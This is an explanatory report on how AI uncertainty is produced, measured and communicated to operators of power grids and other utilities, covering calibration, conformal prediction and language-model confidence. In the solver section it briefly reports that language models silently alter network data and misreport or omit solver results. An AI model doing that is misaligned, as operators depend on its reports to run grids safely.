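# Communicating AI uncertainty to operators of power grids and other utilities

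## What do operators decide on AI advice, and what do they need to know about its uncertainty?

Operators are the people on shift who monitor and control power grids, water systems and industrial plants, and who are responsible for running them safely. AI systems now give them forecasts, alarms, recommended actions and written answers. An advisory is any such output that informs an operator's decision. Some advisories are wrong, and operators usually have to decide before finding out which ones. Weather forecasters, psychologists and engineers have long studied how to communicate uncertainty to people who must act on advice, but little of that research has involved operators.

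### The control room

The power grid is the best-documented case. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes three functions in North America. Reliability coordinators oversee a wide region, balancing authorities keep generation equal to demand, and transmission operators run the lines and substations. Their staff monitor power plants, voltages, frequency, reserves and the flow through each line. Software warns them of abnormal conditions, and a contingency analysis repeatedly checks whether the grid would stay within its limits if a piece of equipment failed.

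Much of a grid operator's job is preventing congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer carries, or is expected to carry, more power than it safely can. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French transmission company RTE (2020), lists the remedies. Operators can switch lines to reroute power, draw on batteries, cut consumption by a few percent, or order redispatch, which changes which power plants produce and how much. They mostly search for a solution by hand, using their experience, and check it in a simulator.

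Operators work in teams. Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024), in *Navigating the Future Control Room*, interviewed 16 Nordic specialists in nuclear and grid control, seven of whom had worked as operators. Crews rotate through shifts in fixed roles. Grid operators often read the incoming data separately and meet briefly when they disagree. Operators also train a lot. *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025) reports at least 30 weeks of training a year for more than 100 operators, engineers and other staff at the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of the state's grid. Yet Cassiadoro and colleagues found that control-room staff typically judge risk without a tool for assessing it.

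How much an operator can do with a statement of uncertainty depends on the time available. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in the United States, puts an alarm flood at 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At that pace, an operator has no time to study a range of scenarios and needs to see which alarm matters and whether to believe it.

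For decisions made within the day, operators have time for some checking. Marot and colleagues describe forecasts in five-minute steps over the next few hours, which operators use to simulate possible remedies. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power plant can take hours, so an operator may have to order redispatch before knowing whether the congestion will appear. A day ahead, planners study trends and scheduled outages and prepare possible actions. They know least about what will happen, but they have time to compare scenarios, run a second model or postpone the choice until morning.

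### Four kinds of advisory

A forecast estimates a future quantity or the chance of a future event. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, has built one tool that forecasts the charge in batteries on its grid and another that forecasts demand from large consumers that can vary their use. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), both tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update hourly.

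An alarm signals that a measurement has crossed a limit or that something looks abnormal. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that serves utilities, has built aLLarMa, an application to rank alarms by importance. The application uses a language model to answer plain-English questions about them. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) shows a newer version with "basic suggested actions".

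Those suggestions are another kind of advisory, the recommended action, which proposes something the operator could do. A more developed example is GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch transmission company TenneT that proposes switching actions to relieve congestion.

Some AI advice is a written answer to a question. At the California ISO, an "Advisor Agent" answers questions about operating procedures and past events and cites the documents it draws on. This description comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system with the ISO.

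### How far AI has entered control rooms by late 2026

So far, AI helps more with preparing control-room decisions than with the decisions operators make within minutes. The most advanced example is the California ISO's system for handling planned maintenance outages, which Mainzer still called a pilot at the end of 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes its task as picking out the few relevant paragraphs from hundreds of documents, rather than predicting anything. In 2026 Khuhro reported that the system was in production. Each night it reviews more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and staff can find a procedure in seconds instead of minutes. These are a vendor's figures for speed, and Khuhro gives no rate of wrong or missed findings. The main users are the staff who review outage requests, although a new display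 of spare capacity serves operators directly.

Other grid companies are more tentative. In August 2025 ERCOT listed real-time decision support from language models only as a potential use, and said adoption was slow, partly because staff find AI results hard to interpret. PJM, which coordinates the grid in much of the eastern United States, uses AI to screen applications to connect new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its strategy chief, Khan (2026), rules out talk of autonomous operation and says AI could help with forecasting, outage planning and operator training. EPRI offers aLLarMa as a public demonstration.

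Research is moving faster than deployment. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents an alarm dashboard from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that runs on local computers because utilities' security rules keep such systems off the cloud. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) offers "a first step" towards AI agents that run simulations for transmission companies, and *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) connects a language model to a simulated copy of a grid, using Greek data. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US energy department is funding more such work, including tools to support operators in real time. The American Public Power Association quotes a white paper from the North American reliability body NERC that explains the need behind this interest,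 which is that control-room work increasingly demands attention and abstract reasoning.

Utilities use AI more widely outside the control room, for inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). One obstacle to wider use is a very basic uncertainty. An expert told Wilden (2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*) that few utilities could retrace what information an AI system had used, what steps it had taken and why. New York's regulator has moved to require utilities to report on AI twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

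### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose an advisory gives a 15% chance that a line will overload this evening. Part of the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet, since the wind may drop and a power plant may fail. Even an excellent model would still give a probability, and running it again would not help, so the operator can only prepare for both outcomes.

A forecast may also be uncertain because the model is poor, for example because its builders had too little data or bad data. ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and scattered, and warns that models need continual tuning because the grid keeps changing. Comparing models can expose some of this weakness. ERCOT's battery and demand tools average the forecasts of seven models, from decision trees to support vector regression. The average is probably a better forecast than most of the seven,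 but it doesn't show whether one model differed wildly from the other six or whether all seven were far apart.

The situation may also be unlike anything in the training data. Choi lists extreme cases among the main hurdles to AI in grid operation. ERCOT runs a separate deep-learning model for some extreme weather, and has considered a tool that would warn operators when weather patterns make large forecast errors likely. Such a warning would be valuable because a model's "15%" can be unreliable for a kind of storm that never occurred in its data, yet look the same as the 15% it gives on a mild day.

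These differences call for different responses. If the weather could go either way, the operator should weigh the cost of a precaution. If the uncertainty comes from the model, a second model or a physics-based simulation may resolve it. In an unfamiliar situation, the operator has reason to disregard the figure and use a wider safety margin.

Written answers are a special case because a procedure either requires a step or does not, so the only uncertainty is about the system. At the panel that Khuhro describes, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models invent data categories and sometimes ignore instructions, and that stale data leads to invalid answers. EPRI claims that aLLarMa's guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" (invented content), but its slides give no measured error rate for this claim, so it is best read as a design goal.

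### The action threshold

An operator with a probability in hand still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. The standard answer compares two costs. Suppose a precaution costs C, whatever happens afterwards, and prevents a loss L that would otherwise follow from the event. Let p be the probability of the event. Acting costs C. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when

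C < p × L, that is, when p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold: the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost.

Suppose a power line may overload this evening. Redispatch would cost 20,000 euros and an overload 200,000 euros, so redispatch is worthwhile if the chance of an overload is above 20,000/200,000, or 10%. If an AI advisory reads "85% sure the line will hold", there is a 15% chance of an overload and waiting has an average loss of 30,000 euros. The operator should therefore redispatch, even though the message sounds reassuring. At "92% sure", the average loss falls to 16,000 euros and waiting becomes the better choice. A water utility can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to fill a reservoir before a possible peak in demand.

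The threshold for acting depends on the decision, so two operators with different costs can rightly respond to the same forecast in opposite ways. A forecast that gives a probability lets the operator choose the threshold. An alarm or a recommended action has a built-in threshold, which its designer chose, perhaps without knowing the operator's costs. For example, an alarm set to sound at a 50% chance of overload would not sound this evening.

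The simple rule assumes that the precaution works fully. If redispatch removes only a fraction e of the expected loss, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). If redispatch works half the time, the threshold doubles to 20%, and the 15% chance no longer justifies the cost.

The rule also assumes that the operator is risk-neutral, meaning that a certain loss of 20,000 euros is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing 200,000. Few people would reason that way about an overload that might spread into a blackout. If the company regards the overload as three times as bad as its direct cost, the threshold drops from 10% to about 3.3%. However, an operator whose managers criticise needless redispatch has a personal reason to wait for a probability above 10%.

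The formula assumes that the operator must act now or not at all. If a better forecast will arrive in an hour and the remedy will still be available, waiting may be better than acting now. Operators can often wait to switch a line, but less often to start a power plant.

### Calibration and resolution

The rule works only if the stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One evening cannot confirm or refute a forecast of 15%, so checking calibration requires a record of many such forecasts made under similar conditions. For this reason, panel members in Khuhro's account advised testing each use and each grid area separately rather than assuming that good results in one will carry over to another.

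Operators need forecasts with resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is how well a forecast separates cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. If a line overloads on 5 of every 100 evenings, a forecast that gives a 5% chance of overload every evening is perfectly calibrated, but it has no resolution, so it is useless for telling dangerous evenings from safe ones.

Another forecast gives 40% on ten of the evenings, and four of those bring an overload. It gives about 1% on the other ninety, and one of those does. This forecast is also calibrated. With the costs from the redispatch example and a threshold of 10%, the difference in cost between the two forecasts over 100 evenings is large.

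| How the operator decides | Redispatches | Overloads | Total cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redispatch every evening | 100 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Follow the constant 5% forecast | 0 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Follow the 40% or 1% forecast | 10 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Know the outcome in advance | 5 | 0 | 100,000 |

Forecasters often combine the two qualities in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into parts:

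Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b),

where b is how often the event happens overall. Both forecasts have a calibration error of zero. The constant one has no resolution either and scores 0.0475, which is simply 0.05 × 0.95. The other scores about 0.034.

Poor calibration can do just as much harm until it is corrected. Suppose the better forecast gave 8% on its ten dangerous evenings instead of 40%. It would still distinguish them from the other evenings equally well, but an operator with a 10% threshold would never act and would suffer all five overloads. Once the utility finds from its records that overloads occurred on 40% of the evenings given 8%, it can correct the scale. It can't correct the constant forecast this way, because that forecast contains no information about which evenings are more dangerous.

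### When to follow and when to override

Operators come to trust or distrust a tool, and this affects whether they follow its advice. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), set the goal of appropriate reliance, in which trust matches what the automation can actually do. For advisories, this means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

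A good decision based on a probability can still turn out to have been unnecessary. If the operator redispatches every evening that the advisory gives the line an 85% chance of holding, 85 of every 100 redispatches will prove unnecessary. Redispatching is still the better choice, because all 100 redispatches together cost 2 million euros, against 3 million for doing nothing. Marot and colleagues list outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result rather than by how it was made, among the biases that can harm operators' choices. If a control room reviews advice one incident at a time, its staff are likely to mistake those 85 redispatches for bad decisions.

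Over-reliance also causes harm over time. Marot and colleagues rank it with deskilling among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms. Operators who rely on persuasive recommendations may gradually lose their own knowledge of the grid and not have it when the system fails. In the interviews by Svensson and colleagues, 11 of the 16 specialists thought that more automation could turn the operator into an observer. This is expert opinion about the future rather than a measurement, but the concern recurs across roles and industries.

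Operators who distrust all AI advice equally lose what makes a forecast useful. An operator who doubts the 40% and 1% forecasts equally, and so ignores both, is left with the 5% average and pays 1 million euros instead of 400,000. One interviewee from grid operations came close to this uniform distrust and could not imagine AI handling so complex a system. Operators also cannot check everything when they receive 1,000 alarms an hour.

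An operator's skepticism has to vary with the advice. Lee and See also use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the automation can do. They add that trust should be specific, attached to a particular function and moment rather than to the whole system. An operator might reasonably accept a tool's forecast for an ordinary weekday, check it before a holiday and disregard it in an ice storm, but needs some sign of which case applies.

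Operators may not welcome such signs at first. Cassiadoro and colleagues, drawing on decades of control-room experience, write that staff accept a new tool only if it is accurate, gives a clear message and resolves problems "without ambiguity". Some of the grid specialists whom Svensson and colleagues interviewed hoped that decision support would remove insecurity and differences of opinion. A forecast of a 15% chance of an overload removes neither, and two competent operators may still need their short meeting to decide how to respond.

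## Where does an AI system's confidence figure come from, and can it be believed?

A "15% chance of overload" may be a count of simulations, a calculation from past errors, or a number that a language model wrote when asked. These figures look alike on a screen, but they go wrong in different ways. Hodge, Bessa and colleagues (2017) reported in *Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts* that most utilities still used single-value forecasts, which give no range or probability. One of the main barriers to using uncertainty forecasts was that people in the industry did not understand what these forecasts contained.

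### Counting simulations

Weather forecasters usually get a probability from an ensemble, a set of forecasts made with slightly different starting conditions or with different models. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, says a typical ensemble has 20 to 50 simulations. The share of simulations that show an event is its raw probability. A grid company can convert the wind in each simulation into wind-farm output, and then into the flow through a line. If 8 of 50 simulations overload the line, the raw probability of an overload is 16%.

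Counting simulations gives only a rough probability for rare events. About 8% of the time, an event with a true chance of 5% will not appear in any of 50 simulations. More seriously, all the simulations may share a fault in the model and so give similar wrong results. Forecasters therefore compare past ensembles with what happened and adjust the probabilities.

AI has greatly reduced the time and energy needed to produce ensembles. AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the centre's physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the forecasts differ only because they start from different conditions and the system injects random noise into the model. One forecast takes less than a minute on a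 single graphics processor, so ensembles could become larger and more frequent. ECMWF put version 2 of AIFS ENS into operation on 12 May 2026.

The Belgian weather service's site, meteo.be, reports that the AI ensemble improves on the physics-based ensemble by up to 20% on measures that include surface temperature, which drives much of electricity demand. At its launch, however, the AI ensemble had a coarser resolution, 31 km against 9 km. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* also found the physics-based ensemble more skilful at forecasting wind 10 metres above the ground, when checked against weather stations. Turbines stand much higher, and a data catalogue, *ECMWF AIFS ENS forecast*, lists wind at 100 metres for all 51 members of the AI ensemble. Wind-power forecasters can therefore use each member as a scenario, but they still have good reason to keep the physics-based ensemble.

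Chinese energy-storage companies have begun to use AI weather forecasts in dispatch and trading, according to Lu's (2026) Chinese-language article *From "Living off the Weather" to "Trading by the Day"*. The article's performance figures come from a vendor. Ye Dong of the Chinese Meteorological Society told the reporter that weather products still lacked a "translation" into grid terms, and recommended turning their probabilities into risk limits that a power system can plan around.

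### Learning a range or a score from past data

A model can also learn a range directly. Quantile regression trains it to estimate a level that the outcome will stay below a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. For the 95% level, the training penalty is 0.95 points for each megawatt the outcome is above the estimate and 0.05 points for each megawatt it is below. The total penalty is lowest when the outcome exceeds the estimate 5% of the time. Adding a second estimate at the 5% level gives a 90% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time.

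Such intervals can be narrow on calm days and wide on gusty ones, but they aren't guaranteed to contain the outcome at the stated rate on new data. In *The Cost of Coverage*, Somers (2026) tested a quantile-regression model at Kelmarsh, a wind farm in England. The model's day-ahead 90% intervals contained the outcome only 83% of the time.

Many alarm tools are classifiers, which sort cases into types such as "fault" and "no fault". A typical classifier adds up the evidence into a raw score z and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

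output score = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function converts a raw score of 2.2 into a confidence figure of 90%. That figure may not be a reliable probability, because a large model can fit its training examples so closely that its scores become too extreme. Engineers usually correct this by recalibration, using cases the model has not seen to find an adjustment that makes scores match outcomes. Temperature scaling, one of the simplest methods, divides every raw score by the same number. Dividing by 2 turns 2.2 into 1.1 and lowers the confidence figure from 90% to 75%. The alarms stay in the same order, so recalibration does not improve resolution.

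Recalibration matters most where events are rare. Engineers often train a fault detector on equal numbers of faulty and normal cases, because otherwise it would have too few examples of faults to learn from. Suppose such a detector gives a score of 90%, or odds of 9:1, in a control room where only 1% of cases are faults. Normal cases outnumber faults 99 to 1 there, so the odds must be divided by 99. That makes them 1:11, or about an 8% chance of a fault. An operator who took the 90% at face value would expect most of these alarms to be real, when about 11 in 12 would be false.

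### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any forecast, whatever model made it. Suppose a grid company takes 99 past forecasts of wind power and records how far off each one was, whether too high or too low. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 140 MW. Its 90% interval for the next forecast is then plus or minus 140 MW, so a forecast of 1,200 MW becomes a range from 1,060 to 1,340 MW.

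The next error will be the hundredth. If it comes from the same conditions as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is why the company takes the 90th error. In general, with n past errors and an accepted miss rate of α, the company takes the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Under the same condition, the method works for any distribution of errors and any model, though a bad model produces a wide interval.

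Conformal prediction requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Wind forecasting breaks this assumption because windy hours tend to follow windy hours, seasons change and turbines age. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) lists dependence over time and shifting conditions as the main obstacles to using conformal prediction for solar and wind forecasts.

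Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average. Suppose 10 of every 100 days are stormy, and the 140 MW margin is wide enough on 94% of calm days but only 54% of stormy ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54%, or 90%, as promised. But the margin is wider than 90% coverage requires on calm days, and too narrow on almost half of stormy days, when the operator needs it most.

Somers found this pattern in real data from Kelmarsh and a second wind farm, Penmanshiel in Scotland. Somers applied conformal prediction to six forecasting methods, moving both ends of each method's interval outward or inward according to recent misses. This brought overall coverage close to 90% for every method. In day-ahead forecasts, however, the intervals from several methods contained the actual output too often in light winds and not often enough in strong ones. High-wind periods were rare but accounted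 for more than a third of the energy that fell outside the intervals. Almost all of it was more power than expected, which could overload a line.

One remedy is to sort past errors by forecast wind speed and calculate a separate margin for each group. Somers used three groups, with boundaries at 5 and 11 metres per second. Coverage for high-wind forecasts rose to between 87% and 92%, and the intervals became slightly narrower on average. The energy missed in high winds fell by more than 40%.

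The remedy depends on the weather forecast putting the day in the right group. In 16% of high-wind periods, the forecast had predicted only average wind. The "90%" intervals for those periods contained the outcome about 55% of the time, with or without the separate margins.

Another remedy is to adjust the margin continually, widening it after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a success. Even when Somers picked the best adaptive rule with hindsight, the rule improved a combined score of margin width and misses by only 3.5% on average for forecasts 30 minutes ahead, and made it 1% worse for forecasts a day ahead. A likely reason is that the weather has already changed by the time a miss is known.

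### Checking the figure against outcomes

A utility can test any of these figures by recording how often the tool's predictions come true. Suppose a tool issues 100 alerts at 80% confidence and 60 of them come true. A reliability diagram plots stated probability along the bottom and observed frequency up the side, so these alerts make a point at 80% across and 60% up. A perfectly calibrated tool would have all its points on the diagonal. This point lies below it, which means the tool is overconfident.

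The Brier score gives the same evidence as a number. Each of the 60 true alerts has a squared gap of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the 40 false ones has a gap of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is

(60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64)/100 = 0.28.

If the tool had given 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is the calibration error, (0.8 − 0.6)². Even a tool that gave 50% every time, favoring neither outcome, would have scored better, at 0.25.

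The result is convincing because there were 100 alerts. If each alert really had an 80% chance of coming true, the total that did would typically be within about 4 of 80, so 60 is very unlikely to be bad luck. If there had been only ten alerts and six had come true, the utility could not tell whether the tool was overconfident or unlucky, because a calibrated tool would do that badly or worse about 12% of the time.

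Grid emergencies are so rare that operators seldom have even ten cases against which to check a confidence figure. A tool that gives four emergency alerts a year at 80% confidence would take 25 years to produce 100 of them, and by then both the grid and the tool would have changed. A long period without emergencies is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an emergency is 1% each evening, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 evenings. Conformal prediction is also limited by the number of past cases, because a 99% interval needs at least 99 past errors, and with exactly 99 its margin is the largest error so far.

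Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, did not calculate calibration error for a set of 34 difficult cases because such estimates are unstable in small samples. A utility can get more data by including milder events, such as ordinary overloads alongside emergencies, but it then has to assume that the tool is equally well calibrated for both. The wind-farm results give reason to doubt that assumption.

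### Getting a figure from a language model

A confidence score is the figure an AI system gives for how likely its own output is to be right. There are three main kinds for language models. The first comes from the probabilities the model assigns, at each step in producing text, to every word or part of a word that could come next. If an operator asks whether a procedure requires a second check, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 92%, that number can serve as a confidence score.

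This method is less reliable for longer answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that simple word probabilities often fail to capture confidence in free text. One reason is that they measure the choice of wording as well as the content. If a correct answer has three equally good wordings, each with a probability of 30%, none of them looks likely, even though the model would give the right answer 90% of the time. Multiplying word probabilities also gives longer answers lower figures. If each word in a 40-word answer has a probability of 98%, the whole answer has a probability of only 45%.

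Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If eight of ten answers say that the check is required, the score is 80%. This avoids the problem of wording but takes ten times the computation. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, for example because it has an old version of the procedure. Asking a different company's model may help less than expected. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six companies on the same finance questions and found that they tended to fail on the same ones, though the strength of this link depended on the grading method.

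The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reply is just more text. The model has learned how people express confidence, rather than how often its own answers are right. A variant asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to the word "True". In the conversations that *Not One Belief* (2026) examined, this figure separated right from wrong answers well but barely changed when the question was repeated.

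Researchers nevertheless now usually measure the confidence a model states. Companies often withhold the probabilities their commercial models assign to words, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that training on human feedback can distort those probabilities anyway. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the stated confidence of models trained this way was more reliable than their word probabilities.

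### How well calibrated are language models?

The best models are now fairly well calibrated on some tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which were practically unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

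Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers in each confidence band, weighted by the number of answers in the band. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, while several older models were above 0.4. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly calibrated in its highest confidence band but off by 0.5 in its worst.

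Results on harder tasks are less reassuring. Sánchez asked models to answer finance questions from a folder of documents, first with only the relevant documents and then with many irrelevant ones added. The finance figures in the table cover only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol on medical questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model choose open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, then try to solve them.

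| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Finance, relevant documents only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finance, with irrelevant documents | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finance, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finance, with irrelevant documents | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medical examination questions | 97.3% | 82.7% |
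| GPT-6 Sol | Difficult diagnoses | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open mathematical problems | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The finance results come from only 41 questions. An audit also found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller. Even so, stated confidence was higher than the share right or solved in every row of the table except the first. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it put all its answers in the 90–100% band, so the figure would not have helped an operator decide which answers to check.

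More reasoning does not reliably make an AI system's confidence figure more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence on logic problems before and after solving them. The model's calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47, which suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty.

A badly calibrated figure can still be useful for ranking. Khaitan and colleagues found that, in pairs of one problem the model solved and one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that AI agents' confidence scores help to rank their actions but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities.

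Better calibration may not improve how well confidence figures rank answers by reliability, either. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and whose developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities. Jev was better calibrated on the examination questions, with a calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol. But among the half of its answers with the highest confidence, each model was right about 94% of the time.

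A utility can't apply these numbers from medicine or mathematics to its own procedures. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared several models that, like Jev, choose among fixed options. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%. The sensible course is to collect a few hundred real questions from the control room, have experts mark the answers, and recalibrate the confidence figures on those.

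### When a language model calls a solver

Many grid assistants have the language model call a power-flow solver, a program that calculates voltages and line flows from the network's equations, instead of doing the calculation itself. The solver's result may also be wrong, but for different reasons. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a trusted tool as one whose assumptions are explicit and whose output engineers can check, for example by testing whether the calculation converged and whether power in and power out balance. There is no such test for a language model's text. In one of the tutorial's examples, GPT-4o gave four figures for a set of electrical loads. Three were correct, but it gave the reactive power as 100 var when it should have been about 155, and nothing distinguished the wrong figure from the correct ones.

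*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) measured how much outside tools and data help language models answer questions on power systems. Without tools, the best of ten models, GPT-5.4, got 73.5% of 200 questions right overall and 62.5% of those on whether a network would break its operating limits. When it received verified network data, its score on questions about which parts of a network connect to which rose from 70% to 97.5%.

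In a separate test, GPT-5.4 had to find the best places for small generators on a network. It succeeded in 20% of cases alone and in 70% with five rounds of feedback from a solver. In the remaining cases, the solver correctly evaluated every layout the model proposed but could not supply the better one that the model never tried.

Errors can also enter before and after the calculation. *PFAgent* (2026) cites evidence that general-purpose models silently alter network data when they write code for a solver, which then gives an exact answer for the wrong network. Afterwards, the model may misreport a value or omit a violation. *GridMind* (2025) instructs its language model never to invent solver results, but this is a weaker safeguard than checking the model's answer. The smart-grid tutorial proposes an automatic gate that compares every number in the final answer with the solver's output and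 reports a failure if they differ. Even with tools, models make many mistakes in finding and combining evidence. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' *PowerBench* (2026), the best of nine models answered 74.2% of 300 equipment-analysis questions correctly.

If an assistant reports that a line will reach 96% of its limit, the operator needs to know which network and forecast went into the solver and whether the reported figure matches the solver's output. The language model's confidence in its own sentence is mostly irrelevant. The solver also takes the wind forecast as given, so to get a probability of overload, the assistant has to run the solver once for each member of a weather ensemble and count the runs in which the line overloads.

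### Warnings that a case is unfamiliar

All these figures depend on past data, so some systems include a separate check for cases unlike anything in that data. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed such a system for operators who oversee ship refuelling. It forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread and gives confidence bounds. An "input guard" first rejects sensor readings with the wrong format or an impossible value. A monitor then alerts the operator to inputs outside the range of the training data, and the operator can override the forecast. The emergency shutdown works independently of the AI, so a failure of the monitor can't disable it. The forecasts did well on data from an experimental channel, but Flehmig and colleagues had no open data from a real ship's tank space.

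Engineers can detect unfamiliar cases by measuring how far a new input lies from the nearest training examples, or by training several models on the same data and checking whether they disagree. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider approach in safety standards, in which developers define the conditions a system is built for, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback.

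Language models are poor at raising such warnings themselves. Chowdhury and colleagues tested ten models, which were right on 78% of questions that contained enough information. When a question did not contain enough, the right response was to decline, and the models did so only 41% of the time. In the medical tests, GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the correct option.

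A monitor also can't catch an input that looks ordinary but is wrong. In the worst cases at the two British wind farms, the weather forecast showed average wind, which appeared thousands of times in the models' training data, while the real wind was high. Only another source, such as live measurements from the turbines or a second weather model, could have shown the operator that the interval was too narrow.

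## Do words such as "likely" tell an operator how probable something is?

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes an intelligence estimate that its own authors understood in different ways. In March 1951, Kent and his colleagues on the CIA's Board of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior State Department planner took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

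An operator who reads that an overload is a "serious possibility" has the same problem. If redispatch is cheap and the threshold for acting is a 10% probability, any of the board's readings would justify redispatching. If the threshold is 50%, the decision depends on which board member's reading the operator shares.

### One phrase, many numbers

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues later measured this spread in *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986). They showed people pairs of partly shaded wheels and asked which one a word such as "probable" described better. They used the answers to draw a curve for each person showing how well the word fitted different probabilities. The curves were reliable for each person but differed considerably between people. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely"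 to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%.

People agree on the order of the words, but often not on the probability each one expresses. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people in the United States what probability a speaker had in mind when using each of 14 expressions. As a group, the participants gave higher numbers to more confident expressions. But on average, two people choosing from a scale in steps of five points gave the same number only about 18% of the time.

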